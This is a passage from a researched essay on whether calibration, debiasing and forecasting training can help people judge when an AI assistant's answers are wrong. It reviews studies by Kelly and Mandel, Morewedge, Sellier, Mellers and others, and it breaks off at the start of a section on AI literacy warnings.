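Companies now sell calibration training to organisations. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested one such course, from Hubbard Decision Research, on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with outcome and performance feedback.

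The course teaches a four-step routine:

1. Make a first estimate. If the question asks for a range, start with a very wide one.
2. Imagine a choice between two ways to win $1,000. In one, you win if your answer is right. In the other, you spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals your stated confidence. If you would rather bet on your answer, raise your confidence, and if you would rather spin the wheel, lower it. Repeat until you have no preference.
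3. Assume that your estimate is wrong, think of plausible reasons why, and revise it.
4. Make any adjustment that your feedback on earlier tests recommends.

The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another about two days after it. In each test, they judged 20 true-or-false statements, each comparing the populations of two cities, and rated their confidence in each answer. For 20 other questions, they had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

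Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges, far fewer than 90% of which contained the true figure. The course reduced this overconfidence by more than one standard deviation. On the true-or-false statements, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and significantly more so after it. Their accuracy on these statements fell from 80% to 76%, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

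After the course, the analysts' ranges were still too narrow, while their true-or-false judgments were too cautious. These errors largely offset each other in the average bias across both tasks, which fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point. The paper's averages imply that fewer than 80% of the analysts' 90% ranges contained the true figure even after the course.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging what they knew. With better judgment, the analysts would have lowered their confidence where it was too high and raised it where it was too low. Instead, they became less confident on both tasks, which helped on one and hurt on the other. Improvement on one task also did not correlate significantly with improvement on the other, although both were about city populations. The course encourages lower confidence.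 It covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and trainees learn to start with very wide ranges and to consider why they might be wrong, but never why they might be right.

The correlation is the weakest part of this argument. Each test had only 20 questions of each type, so chance had a large effect on every analyst's measured improvement and would hide a modest correlation between the two tasks.

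The study also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice or from something else that happened in between. Such changes do occur: in Stone and Opel's experiment, the students without feedback improved on one measure. A difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation for the true-or-false result. Kelly and Mandel matched the two sets of statements for difficulty, and if the second set was a little harder, that would normally have made people less underconfident. The improvement on ranges is probably too large for retesting alone to explain. The shift on true-or-false statements was about a third of that size, and a control group could well change the estimate.

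A much shorter course has shown small benefits for real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) ran a tournament in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than 30 minutes. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they compared students who were similar on recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences could account for part of the gain. The study is still useful evidence that a short course can help with forecasts made over a whole season, not only with trivia questions on the same afternoon.

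### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are the usual examples of very well-calibrated professionals. In data that Plous presents, the probabilities US forecasters give for rain or snow almost perfectly match how often it falls, while doctors are badly overconfident when they diagnose pneumonia.

Weather forecasters' work resembles a permanent calibration course. They answer the same kind of question every day, give the answer as a number, and learn a day later whether it rained. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every forecast should carry a number. Bridge players also get a clear result soon after each judgment. Stone and Opel add that meteorologists receive training in calibration, whereas medical schools mostly teach the signs of illness and say little about turning them into probabilities.

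These comparisons are suggestive, but they are not experiments. Forecasters and doctors differ in many ways besides feedback, and some of the gap may come from how hard their questions are. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted in 1976 that forecasters' good results when estimating ranges, such as for the next day's highest temperature, could come from their training, their experience, their instructions or the quantities they predict. Forecasters also have excellent information about the weather, so feedback on their confidence does not fully explain their success.

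Most AI users work under very different conditions. They ask about unrelated subjects, such as tax forms and recipes, don't write down how sure they are, and may never find out that an answer they accepted was wrong. An organisation could supply some of what is missing by having staff record the probability that each answer in a sample is correct, asking an expert to check the sample, and sending staff the results every week.

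Prompt results also matter for a theoretical reason. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who know how all their earlier judgments turned out should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an assistant takes 100 answers from a database that is either sound, so that nearly all the answers are right, or out of date, so that most are wrong. A user who can't tell which might sensibly give every answer a 60% chance of being right. That user will be badly calibrated in either case, and calibration training would not have helped, though checking five of the answers would have. Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced, even though Lichtenstein had run the best-known training experiments.

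### Choosing feedback for AI users

AI users who learn that they are overconfident know to doubt the AI's answers more, but not which answers to doubt. Suppose a user of the earlier assistant, which got 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, thinks each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If performance feedback leads the user to say 20% every time instead, their Brier score improves only from 0.18 to 0.16, and their discrimination is still zero because they give every answer the same probability.

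Suppose the user also learns where the assistant fails. Of the 1,000 questions, 250 ask for obscure details, and the assistant gets 150 of these wrong. It gets 50 of the other 750 wrong. If the user flags every answer about an obscure detail, they catch 150 of the 200 errors but also raise 100 false alarms among the 800 right answers, which gives a d' of about 1.8. If the user puts the chance of error at 60% for obscure details and 7% for everything else, the Brier score falls to 0.11.

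The numbers in this example are invented, and real failures are rarely so easy to sort. But the example shows why environmental feedback is the better starting point for a course on AI errors. Such feedback could also help people decide which answers to check, something participants in Yazan and colleagues' browsing study did poorly.

The art lecture suggests that users who have learned that an assistant fails on obscure details may conclude that its other answers can be trusted, although a quarter of the errors in this example are in those answers. A trainer can reduce that risk by giving error rates instead of just a list of warning signs. "Wrong on 60% of obscure details and 7% of everything else" leaves some doubt about both groups. Letting people find the pattern in real examples might also help, as it seems to have done with handwriting.

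Performance feedback is still worth giving, preferably after people have learned the signs and tried to use them, because it can show whether their confidence has risen faster than their accuracy. Stone and Opel recommend that training programmes include both kinds of feedback, although no group in their experiment received both. General doubt can also help if it leads people to look up an answer and they have time to do so, because checking can reveal errors that they could not have spotted by reading.

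Environmental feedback also depends on someone knowing how the AI system fails, which changes from model to model. For example, newer models can often answer film questions that an older one nearly always got wrong. A trainer who teaches such patterns has to measure them on the model people use, and again when that model is replaced.

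## Training against biased reasoning

Debiasing training targets how people reason, which changes less than the weak spots of AI models. Lessons about those weak spots need updating with each new model. For AI users, the most relevant target is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who finds a fluent AI answer plausible may search only for pages that agree with it and become more confident in a wrong answer.

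### What the training consists of

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four methods that most later courses combine in some way: warning people about a bias, telling them which way it pushes their judgment, giving them feedback, and coaching them over a longer period.

A typical session starts by naming the bias and giving an example, such as the US intelligence analysts who discounted signs that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Learners then make decisions that tend to bring out the bias and see how often it affected them. They need to see their own results because people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Finally, they learn a way to counter the bias and practise it with feedback.

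The best-known technique against biased reasoning is to consider the opposite, which means asking why one's first judgment could be wrong. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) cites experiments in which this reduced several biases. The calibration course for Canadian analysts described earlier includes a version of it. A user who has read that Monica drives a Fiat 500 could ask what would show this to be false, and look for a picture of her car. Searching for "Monica Fiat 500" would be a weaker test, because it would mostly turn up pages that mention a Fiat 500.

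Other exercises teach people how to test a hypothesis. Suppose a user believes that an assistant's answer is always right when it cites a source. More right answers with sources can't disprove this, so the user should look for a wrong answer with a source, since one is enough to disprove it. In another exercise, a baker uses honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the learner should replace only the honey.

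### Games against videos

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the work and chose six biases that affect analysts. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The game and the video covered the same three biases and suggested ways to counter them, but only the game included practice and personal feedback.

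In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions on limited evidence. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases. The player then learns how biased their decisions were and tries practice problems.

The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation). Of the 243 people who completed the session, 196 took another test eight weeks later. The second experiment covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one gets), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does). Of its 238 participants, 192 took another test after 12 weeks. The table shows how far average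 bias scores fell from their level before training.

| | Right after training | At the delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

The effect on confirmation bias was harder to sustain. The game reduced the bias by 1.09 standard deviations at first but by only 0.58 after eight weeks. The video reduced it by 0.38 at first and 0.26 after eight weeks.

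The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. On a 100-point test of this knowledge in the first experiment, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 and players' from 36 to 59, but the players' own judgments improved more. A quiz on what automation bias means would therefore be a poor test of whether a course had made people less prone to it.

The researchers also tested players on six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game taught. Right after the game, players had improved by 0.78 standard deviations on the taught forms and 0.79 on the others. Eight weeks later, the improvements were 0.24 and 0.65 respectively, though the difference was not significant after adjusting for players' scores before training. Morewedge and colleagues take the gains on untaught forms as a sign that the training generalises.

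Oddly, though, skills people had practised lasted no better than skills they had not. People may have improved partly because they took similar tests three times, and neither experiment had an untrained group that could rule this out. A later trial by Rhodes and colleagues, which Korteling and colleagues describe, included a group who watched an unrelated video. They were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played the games.

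### A test the students did not know about

People who have just finished a course on bias know what the questions afterwards are meant to test. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem by separating the test from the training. They offered the Terry Hughes game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school, as free training in managerial decisions, and 316 of 318 students volunteered. Before or after their session, the students also solved a business case in one of their regular classes. Different staff ran the training and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

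In the case, each student leads a motor-racing team and decides whether to race or withdraw. The possible winnings favour racing unless the engine is likely to fail. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures, with no clear pattern on its own. Another shows the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

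The analysis covered the 290 students who were sure they did not know the case. Of the 108 who had not yet played the game, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Trained students were therefore 13.4 percentage points, or 19%, less likely to make the wrong choice. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave the relative reduction as 29%, but the publisher's abstract now gives 19%, which matches these percentages.

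The effect may have lasted for weeks, but the evidence is weak. Of the 125 students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days before. The difference between these groups was not significant. However, the group with the longer delay chose to race only 9 percentage points less often than untrained students, and with 57 people a gap of that size could easily be chance.

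The students also chose their own training dates, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. The trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades. They also compared only the 94 students who had trained within three days before or after the case. These students should have been more alike, yet the gap was larger, at 48.0% against 72.7%. Both checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, although the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

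A harder problem is that the right answer was also the cautious one. A student whom the game had made wary of everything would have withdrawn too, just as a user who doubts every AI answer does well on a test with only wrong answers. The researchers found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this did not account for their choices. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have been a stronger check. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers respond to the worry that training makes people overcorrect by saying that trained students chose the better option more often, but in this case overcorrection would have led to the same option.

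The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They paid no more attention to temperature, the key to the case. The game seems to have made them less likely to talk themselves into racing, but not much better at finding the reason not to. However, as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge, the students may have written their reasons to fit a choice they had already made.

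Korteling and colleagues object that the case measured only one narrow form of confirmation bias, so students may have learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses but kept their broader habit of favouring what they believe. This concern is reasonable and is consistent with the shortage of new counter-arguments. But they mistake the 19% for the share of students who benefited and call it low, when it is the relative fall in wrong choices. Sellier and colleagues accept in their PsyPost article that the finding rests on a single field experiment and others need to replicate it in new settings.

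### What the reviews found

That experiment is important evidence because there is so little else like it. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had tested debiasing at least 14 days after training, or had tested, without people's knowledge, whether it changed realistic behaviour outside the training. They did not count new questions of a familiar type as transfer. Twelve of the 52 articles they screened qualified. All 12 tested retention, but only the study of the racing case tested transfer.

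Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, mostly aimed at the same six biases. Most found that the games still had an effect after eight or 12 weeks and worked better than videos. Exceptions include an experiment in which no game worked better than a video on the same biases after 12 weeks. In three of the studies, the video did not reduce confirmation bias. Playing a game twice helped in three of the four studies that the reviewers counted. They conclude that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. This is mainly because transfer has hardly been tested; the reviewers found only one transfer test, and its result was positive.

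A newer review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), includes many more studies because it did not require a delayed test. It covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a control group, which means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the reviewers found some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

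This average is far below the figures for the Terry Hughes game. One reason may be that Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, which counts any benefit of repeated testing as an effect of training. The game may also be better than most courses. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the newer review by two of the reviewers, reports that games did better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. But the reviewers found confirmation bias almost impossible to reduce, which is discouraging for anyone hoping such a course will make people question AI answers.

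*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The trial tested a session of about 40 minutes, with a short lecture and a group exercise based on the same racing case. Participants were analysts who assess threats such as floods and nuclear accidents for a European government, and students of risk policy. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, on questions about national risks and on general ones. However, the 56 analysts and 116 students took the second test straight after the training, and there was no untrained group for comparison. After the training, analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average, and students to more than 45%.

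### A whole semester of practice

A longer course produced much larger effects on other biases. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 American undergraduates in a critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses. The critical thinking course taught five rules, such as not inferring a cause from correlation alone and ignoring money already spent that can't be recovered.

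The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who blames a chocolate bar for the next day's acne. Once students had committed to the rule, they spent the rest of the semester practising on harder cases, with problems for different rules mixed. When they missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case. The idea was that people often already know a sound rule but fail to notice when it applies.

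In one test question, a country passes a law against crime, and the crime rate falls by 3% over the next two years. Students rated how strongly this supports the conclusion that the law worked, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). Trained students' average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.7 over the semester, while the other students' stayed at about 4.6. The trained students' average fell further for money already spent, from 5.4 to 1.4. The rule about runs of luck was the only one on which they didn't improve significantly, probably because students already did well on it.

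The test also included two arguments that gave decent support for their conclusions. If the course had only made students more suspicious, their ratings of these arguments should have dropped too, but they barely changed, from 4.2 to 4.0 and from 6.1 to 5.9. Including these arguments is like including correct AI answers in a test of error detection, and it makes the result much easier to interpret than that of the racing case.

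Sixteen months later, 94 of the 397 students answered new questions, and the 28 who had taken the course still did better on the same four rules. However, they rated one of the sound arguments lower than the other students did (5.6 against 6.3), which may mean the course made them more suspicious of arguments in general. Students had also chosen their own courses, each test had only one question per rule, and one of the researchers taught the trained group. The course did not target confirmation bias, and the tests did not involve AI.

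### From less bias to fewer missed errors

Whether this training would help people catch AI errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose an assistant concludes that a law reduced crime because crime fell after it passed. A student from the critical thinking course can spot that flaw without looking anything up, because the rule they learned describes it. The same student couldn't use a rule of reasoning to work out that Monica drives a Toyota or that a drug dose is ten times too high. Debiasing can help with factual errors like these only if it leads people to check and they can recognise the error when they do.

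The number of errors a person catches by checking is roughly the number of wrong answers, multiplied by the share they check and the share of checked errors they recognise. Suppose an assistant gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and a course raises the share of answers a user checks from 40% to 60%. A user who recognises half of the errors they check will catch 20 more, while one who recognises a tenth will catch only four more. Either user will also check 160 more correct answers, which takes time and may produce some false alarms.

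Debiasing might also improve how people check. Considering the opposite could have led the rater who settled on Thomas Vinterberg to set aside the details the AI had supplied and look up the birth years of Danish directors. Such training probably has most to offer in cases like this, where the person is willing to check and could find the answer but looks in the wrong place.

The same habit causes problems when people apply it to everything, because with a little effort they can think of a reason why almost any answer, even a right one, might be wrong. The Canadian analysts' growing underconfidence on true-or-false questions may be an example. AI users should therefore use the technique to decide what evidence to look for, and then judge the answer by that evidence rather than reject it because an objection is easy to imagine.

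An experimenter could test whether a debiasing course helps people use AI by randomly assigning employees to the course or to an unrelated one of the same length. Some weeks later, the employees would handle AI answers as part of their normal work, with no mention of the course. Most of the answers would be correct. The wrong ones would include flawed reasoning, factual errors that employees could catch by looking them up, and errors they lacked the knowledge to catch. The course would have worked if trained employees flagged more of the wrong answers than the other group did, without flagging more of the right ones. Their search records should also show more attempts to find evidence against the AI's answers.

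Nobody appears to have run this test, and none of the debiasing trials above measured how people handle AI answers. The test could include a third group that spends the same time learning where the assistant fails, because an employer choosing between the two courses needs to know which one helps people catch more errors per hour of training.

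## Training and practice in forecasting tournaments

Most of the trials described so far tested people once or twice, hours or weeks after a course. Forecasters, like AI users, have to decide how far to believe a claim that may turn out to be false. In forecasting tournaments they judge real events over months, and one large tournament included randomised experiments on training. It therefore offers some of the best evidence on whether a short course can improve judgment for more than a few weeks.

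### How a tournament works

The organisers ask about future events and word each question so that everyone will agree on the answer by a set date. One question, which opened on 1 September, asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by 31 December 2011. The answer was no. Forecasters give a probability for each possible outcome and can change these as often as they like until the question closes. A forecast counts every day until the forecaster replaces it.

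The tournament used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps for all possible outcomes (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score defined earlier, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't.

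Suppose a forecaster gave Serbia a 40% chance on 1 September and lowered it to 10% on 1 December. The first forecast scores 0.4² + (0.6 − 1)² = 0.32 on each of 91 days, and the second scores 0.02 on each of the remaining 31 days. The forecaster's average for the question is 0.24. It would have been 0.32 without the update, and a constant 50% forecast would have scored 0.50.

One question reveals little about skill, because a good method can still score badly on it. Another question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such deaths, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31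 average for untrained people working alone.

### An hour of training, repeated every year

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed at first, but after two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. The project's forecasters were volunteers, nearly all with university degrees. The project paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, but published rankings of their scores.

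The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a short online course in probability. The course took about 45 minutes at first and never more than an hour, and it included questions to check that people had understood. It taught them to:

- start from a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome occurred
- average several estimates, for example from polls, models and experts
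- use statistical models and past trends where these exist
- watch for common errors such as overconfidence and confirmation bias.

The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone, with the number of people in brackets. The questions changed every year, so only the two scores within a year are comparable.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
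| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant in all four years. However, the table includes only people who tried more than 30 questions, and in the first year fewer trained than untrained people did so, although the project had formed the groups at random. If the course put off the less committed volunteers, those who remained would have scored better even if they had learned nothing. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the gain was largest in the second year, when the groups were almost equal in size. Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved accuracy when they analysed nearly all of the 1,600 or so people who made such forecasts in the first year, including those in teams.

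The comparison class may be the most useful part of the course. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of the course's principles they had used for a forecast. Forecasts with comparison classes ticked had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those with nothing ticked. Part of this gap may come from the questions, since events with a clear track record are probably easier to forecast. The project did not test the principles separately.

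The gain in the fourth year does not show that one lesson lasted four years, because the project gave the training at the start of each forecasting year, revised it every time and let trainees reopen it whenever they wanted. Most returning forecasters stayed in the same group, so trained veterans could learn from several versions. The longest time between a lesson and a forecast was about ten months, during which trainees kept forecasting and regularly saw their scores.

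Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones at both the start and the end of each year. An hour of training can therefore help for most of a year if people keep practising, get feedback and have the material to hand. Practice and feedback cannot explain the difference between the groups, because untrained forecasters had both, but they may have kept the training effective. The experiment does not measure retention without practice, because no group took the course, stopped forecasting for several months and was then tested.

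### What practice added

A year of making forecasts and receiving scores seems to have taught untrained people little. In the second year, untrained people who had already forecast for a year had an average Brier score of 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the returning forecasters did slightly worse than the newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33. The comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to return.

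Forecasters who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. The project called this "targeted practice", but it may not be practice in the usual sense, because someone who revises a forecast can use newer information, and the most motivated people probably revise most often. In the first year, trained forecasters working alone made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.35, but this difference accounted for only a small part of the benefit of training. Mellers and colleagues also found that training still helped after they adjusted for how often people updated and when they first answered.

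Untrained forecasters showed little improvement from one year to the next, even though they received far better feedback than most AI users do. AI users may therefore learn little from daily use.

### Confidence over three years

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues studied how training affected confidence. They analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the competition's first three years. For each forecast, they measured confidence as the probability the person gave to the outcome they thought most likely, then checked whether that outcome occurred. The table shows the averages, with small mismatches due to rounding.

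| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training roughly halved overconfidence. About two-thirds of that change came from lower confidence and one-third from higher accuracy. Teams showed a drop of about the same size, but it was not statistically significant. This pattern partly resembles the effect of performance feedback in laboratory studies, which mostly lowers people's confidence.

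The benefit of training did not fade during the year. Moore and colleagues had expected that it might, and were surprised that trained people were still less overconfident many months after the lesson. People with three years' forecasting experience were no better calibrated than people with one. It is less clear whether calibration improved within a year, because the researchers report an improvement in one passage and none in another.

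Learning and forgetting may have cancelled each other out, though Moore and colleagues call this speculation. Forecasters also had little room to improve. Even untrained forecasters working alone were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 in earlier research.

Forecasters were worst calibrated when they felt certain. Outcomes they rated at 100% occurred only 84% of the time, while those they rated at 95% occurred 90% of the time. Many of the failures came from people who said they were certain soon after a question opened. In the first two years, these early, certain forecasts were right only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to forecasters not updating them. People who considered themselves more expert on a question were not consistently more accurate or better calibrated, so trainers should hesitate to excuse employees from a course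 because they say they know the subject.

### Teams and top performers

Working in a team improved accuracy more than training did. The project randomly assigned some people to online teams of up to 25 members, or 15 in the second year, who shared news and questioned each other's reasons. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. This group was more accurate than people without that information but less accurate than the teams, which suggests that teams benefited from more than seeing each other's forecasts.

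The next table shows average Brier scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the last week, people working alone scored 0.02 better if they had taken the course, while untrained people scored 0.10 better if they were in a team. The 0.10 difference also reflects some instruction, because even "untrained" team members received a lesson in working together, which covered how to explain a forecast, criticise constructively and demand good evidence.

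The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people whom the project put into five elite teams for the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that, two years in a row, top performers' results did not fall back towards the average, as would be expected if their success had been due to luck. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the project's forecasters, also found that skill was consistent over time. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

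Superforecasters were not chosen at random, so their lead does not measure the effect of any training. They also had able teammates and a title to live up to, and they worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Some of them had probably been lucky in the first year, and the new conditions may have offset the drop in performance that would otherwise have followed. An employer could easily mistake the effect of selection for the effect of a course on AI errors. If only the best trainees go on to review AI output, their results will look good even if the course taught them nothing.

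### Less noise or more information?

A forecaster's Brier score can improve because they have learned to interpret events better or because their probability estimates have become less erratic. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to separate these causes. They explain its three parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%.

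- **Bias** is a consistent error in one direction. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high.
- **Information** makes forecasts vary with the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.
- **Noise** makes forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who sees the toss of some other coin, and takes it for the first toss, will also say 50% or 0%, but to no purpose.

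In the model, all the evidence that bears on an event adds up to a number, Z\*, with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of that number, Z. The three parts are then:

Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

Information = covariance of Z and Z\*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect foresight, and noise has no upper limit. A positive bias means forecasters expect too much change in the world. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts as they stood 30 days before each question was settled. They estimated each comparison separately, so the figures for the same group differ slightly from row to row.

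| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: untrained → trained | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| In teams: untrained → trained | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Trained: alone → in a team | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 |

Among people working alone, training cut noise by almost a quarter but barely changed bias or information. This was unexpected, because the project had designed the course to correct biases. Training may have added a little information in teams, where members could share what they found. Working in a team increased information much more clearly, and superforecasters had the most information.

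Training improved discrimination slightly by reducing random scatter in the forecasts. Scatter blurs the difference between events that will happen and events that won't, so a forecaster who removes some of it can separate them better without knowing anything new. For people working alone, the estimates in the table imply that the correlation between Z and Z\* rose from about 0.30 to 0.33. This is consistent with the finding by Mellers and colleagues that training improved discrimination as well as calibration.

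Some of the reduction in noise may come from caution. The model counts overconfidence as noise, because forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100% vary more than the evidence justifies. The course warned people about overconfidence, and trained forecasters did become less confident. Satopää and colleagues also suggest that the course taught people what probabilities mean. For example, 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 but 90% only 9 to 1, and someone who understands the difference will use the two more consistently. The researchers acknowledge that the noise estimate could include systematic effects missing from the model, but they consider this implausible after tests on simulated and experimental data.

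According to the model, eliminating noise would halve the Brier score of untrained people working alone, while eliminating bias would lower it by a third. AI users are probably noisy too, and may flag an answer in the morning but accept a very similar one when tired or in a hurry. A fixed routine, such as always starting from the assistant's known error rate on that type of question, might make these decisions more consistent. To gain information in the model's sense, users would also have to learn which answers are likely to be wrong. The forecasting course gave people working alone little help with that kind of learning.

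### From world events to AI answers

Tournaments remove several of the difficulties that AI users face. IARPA chose questions whose answers were far from obvious, so forecasters knew they should be unsure, while AI users often have to notice for themselves when to doubt an answer. Forecasting questions also come without arguments for either answer, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with fluent reasons to believe it. The course taught people to forecast world events, and a person could become good at that and still accept a well-written falsehood.

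Forecasters also know when each question will close and what will count as a yes, and they see their score afterwards, whereas many AI users never find out the correct answer. Moore and colleagues suspect that good, regular feedback was important to their forecasters' calibration, but acknowledge that people seldom get it in daily life. The volunteers were also not typical of people whose employer sends them on a course. Those who worked alone spent about four hours a week forecasting and explaining their reasons, for little money.

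The comparison class is probably the easiest part of the course to adapt. An AI user would ask how often the assistant has been wrong about, say, page references, instead of how often countries in Serbia's position have become candidates within four months. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether people use such figures when a persuasive answer is already on the screen.

AI systems have largely caught up with human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus still beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI models had probably drawn level with superforecasters on its own benchmark. Like other AI users, forecasters who consult such a system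 now have to decide when to overrule it, and the Good Judgment Project's course was not designed to teach them how to do that with a system roughly as skilled as they are.

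## Lessons and warnings about AI mistakes

The courses described so far taught people about their own judgment. A more direct approach is to teach them that AI makes mistakes, why it makes them and what to do about them. Educators call this AI literacy, which covers knowing how AI systems work, using them well and judging what they produce. Such lessons range from one sentence on a screen to a 20-hour course. They are easy to prepare because they don't require collecting AI answers and establishing which ones are wrong. But a person can know that an assistant makes mistakes and still be unable to spot one, and experiments on these lessons have had mixed results.

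### A one-line warning

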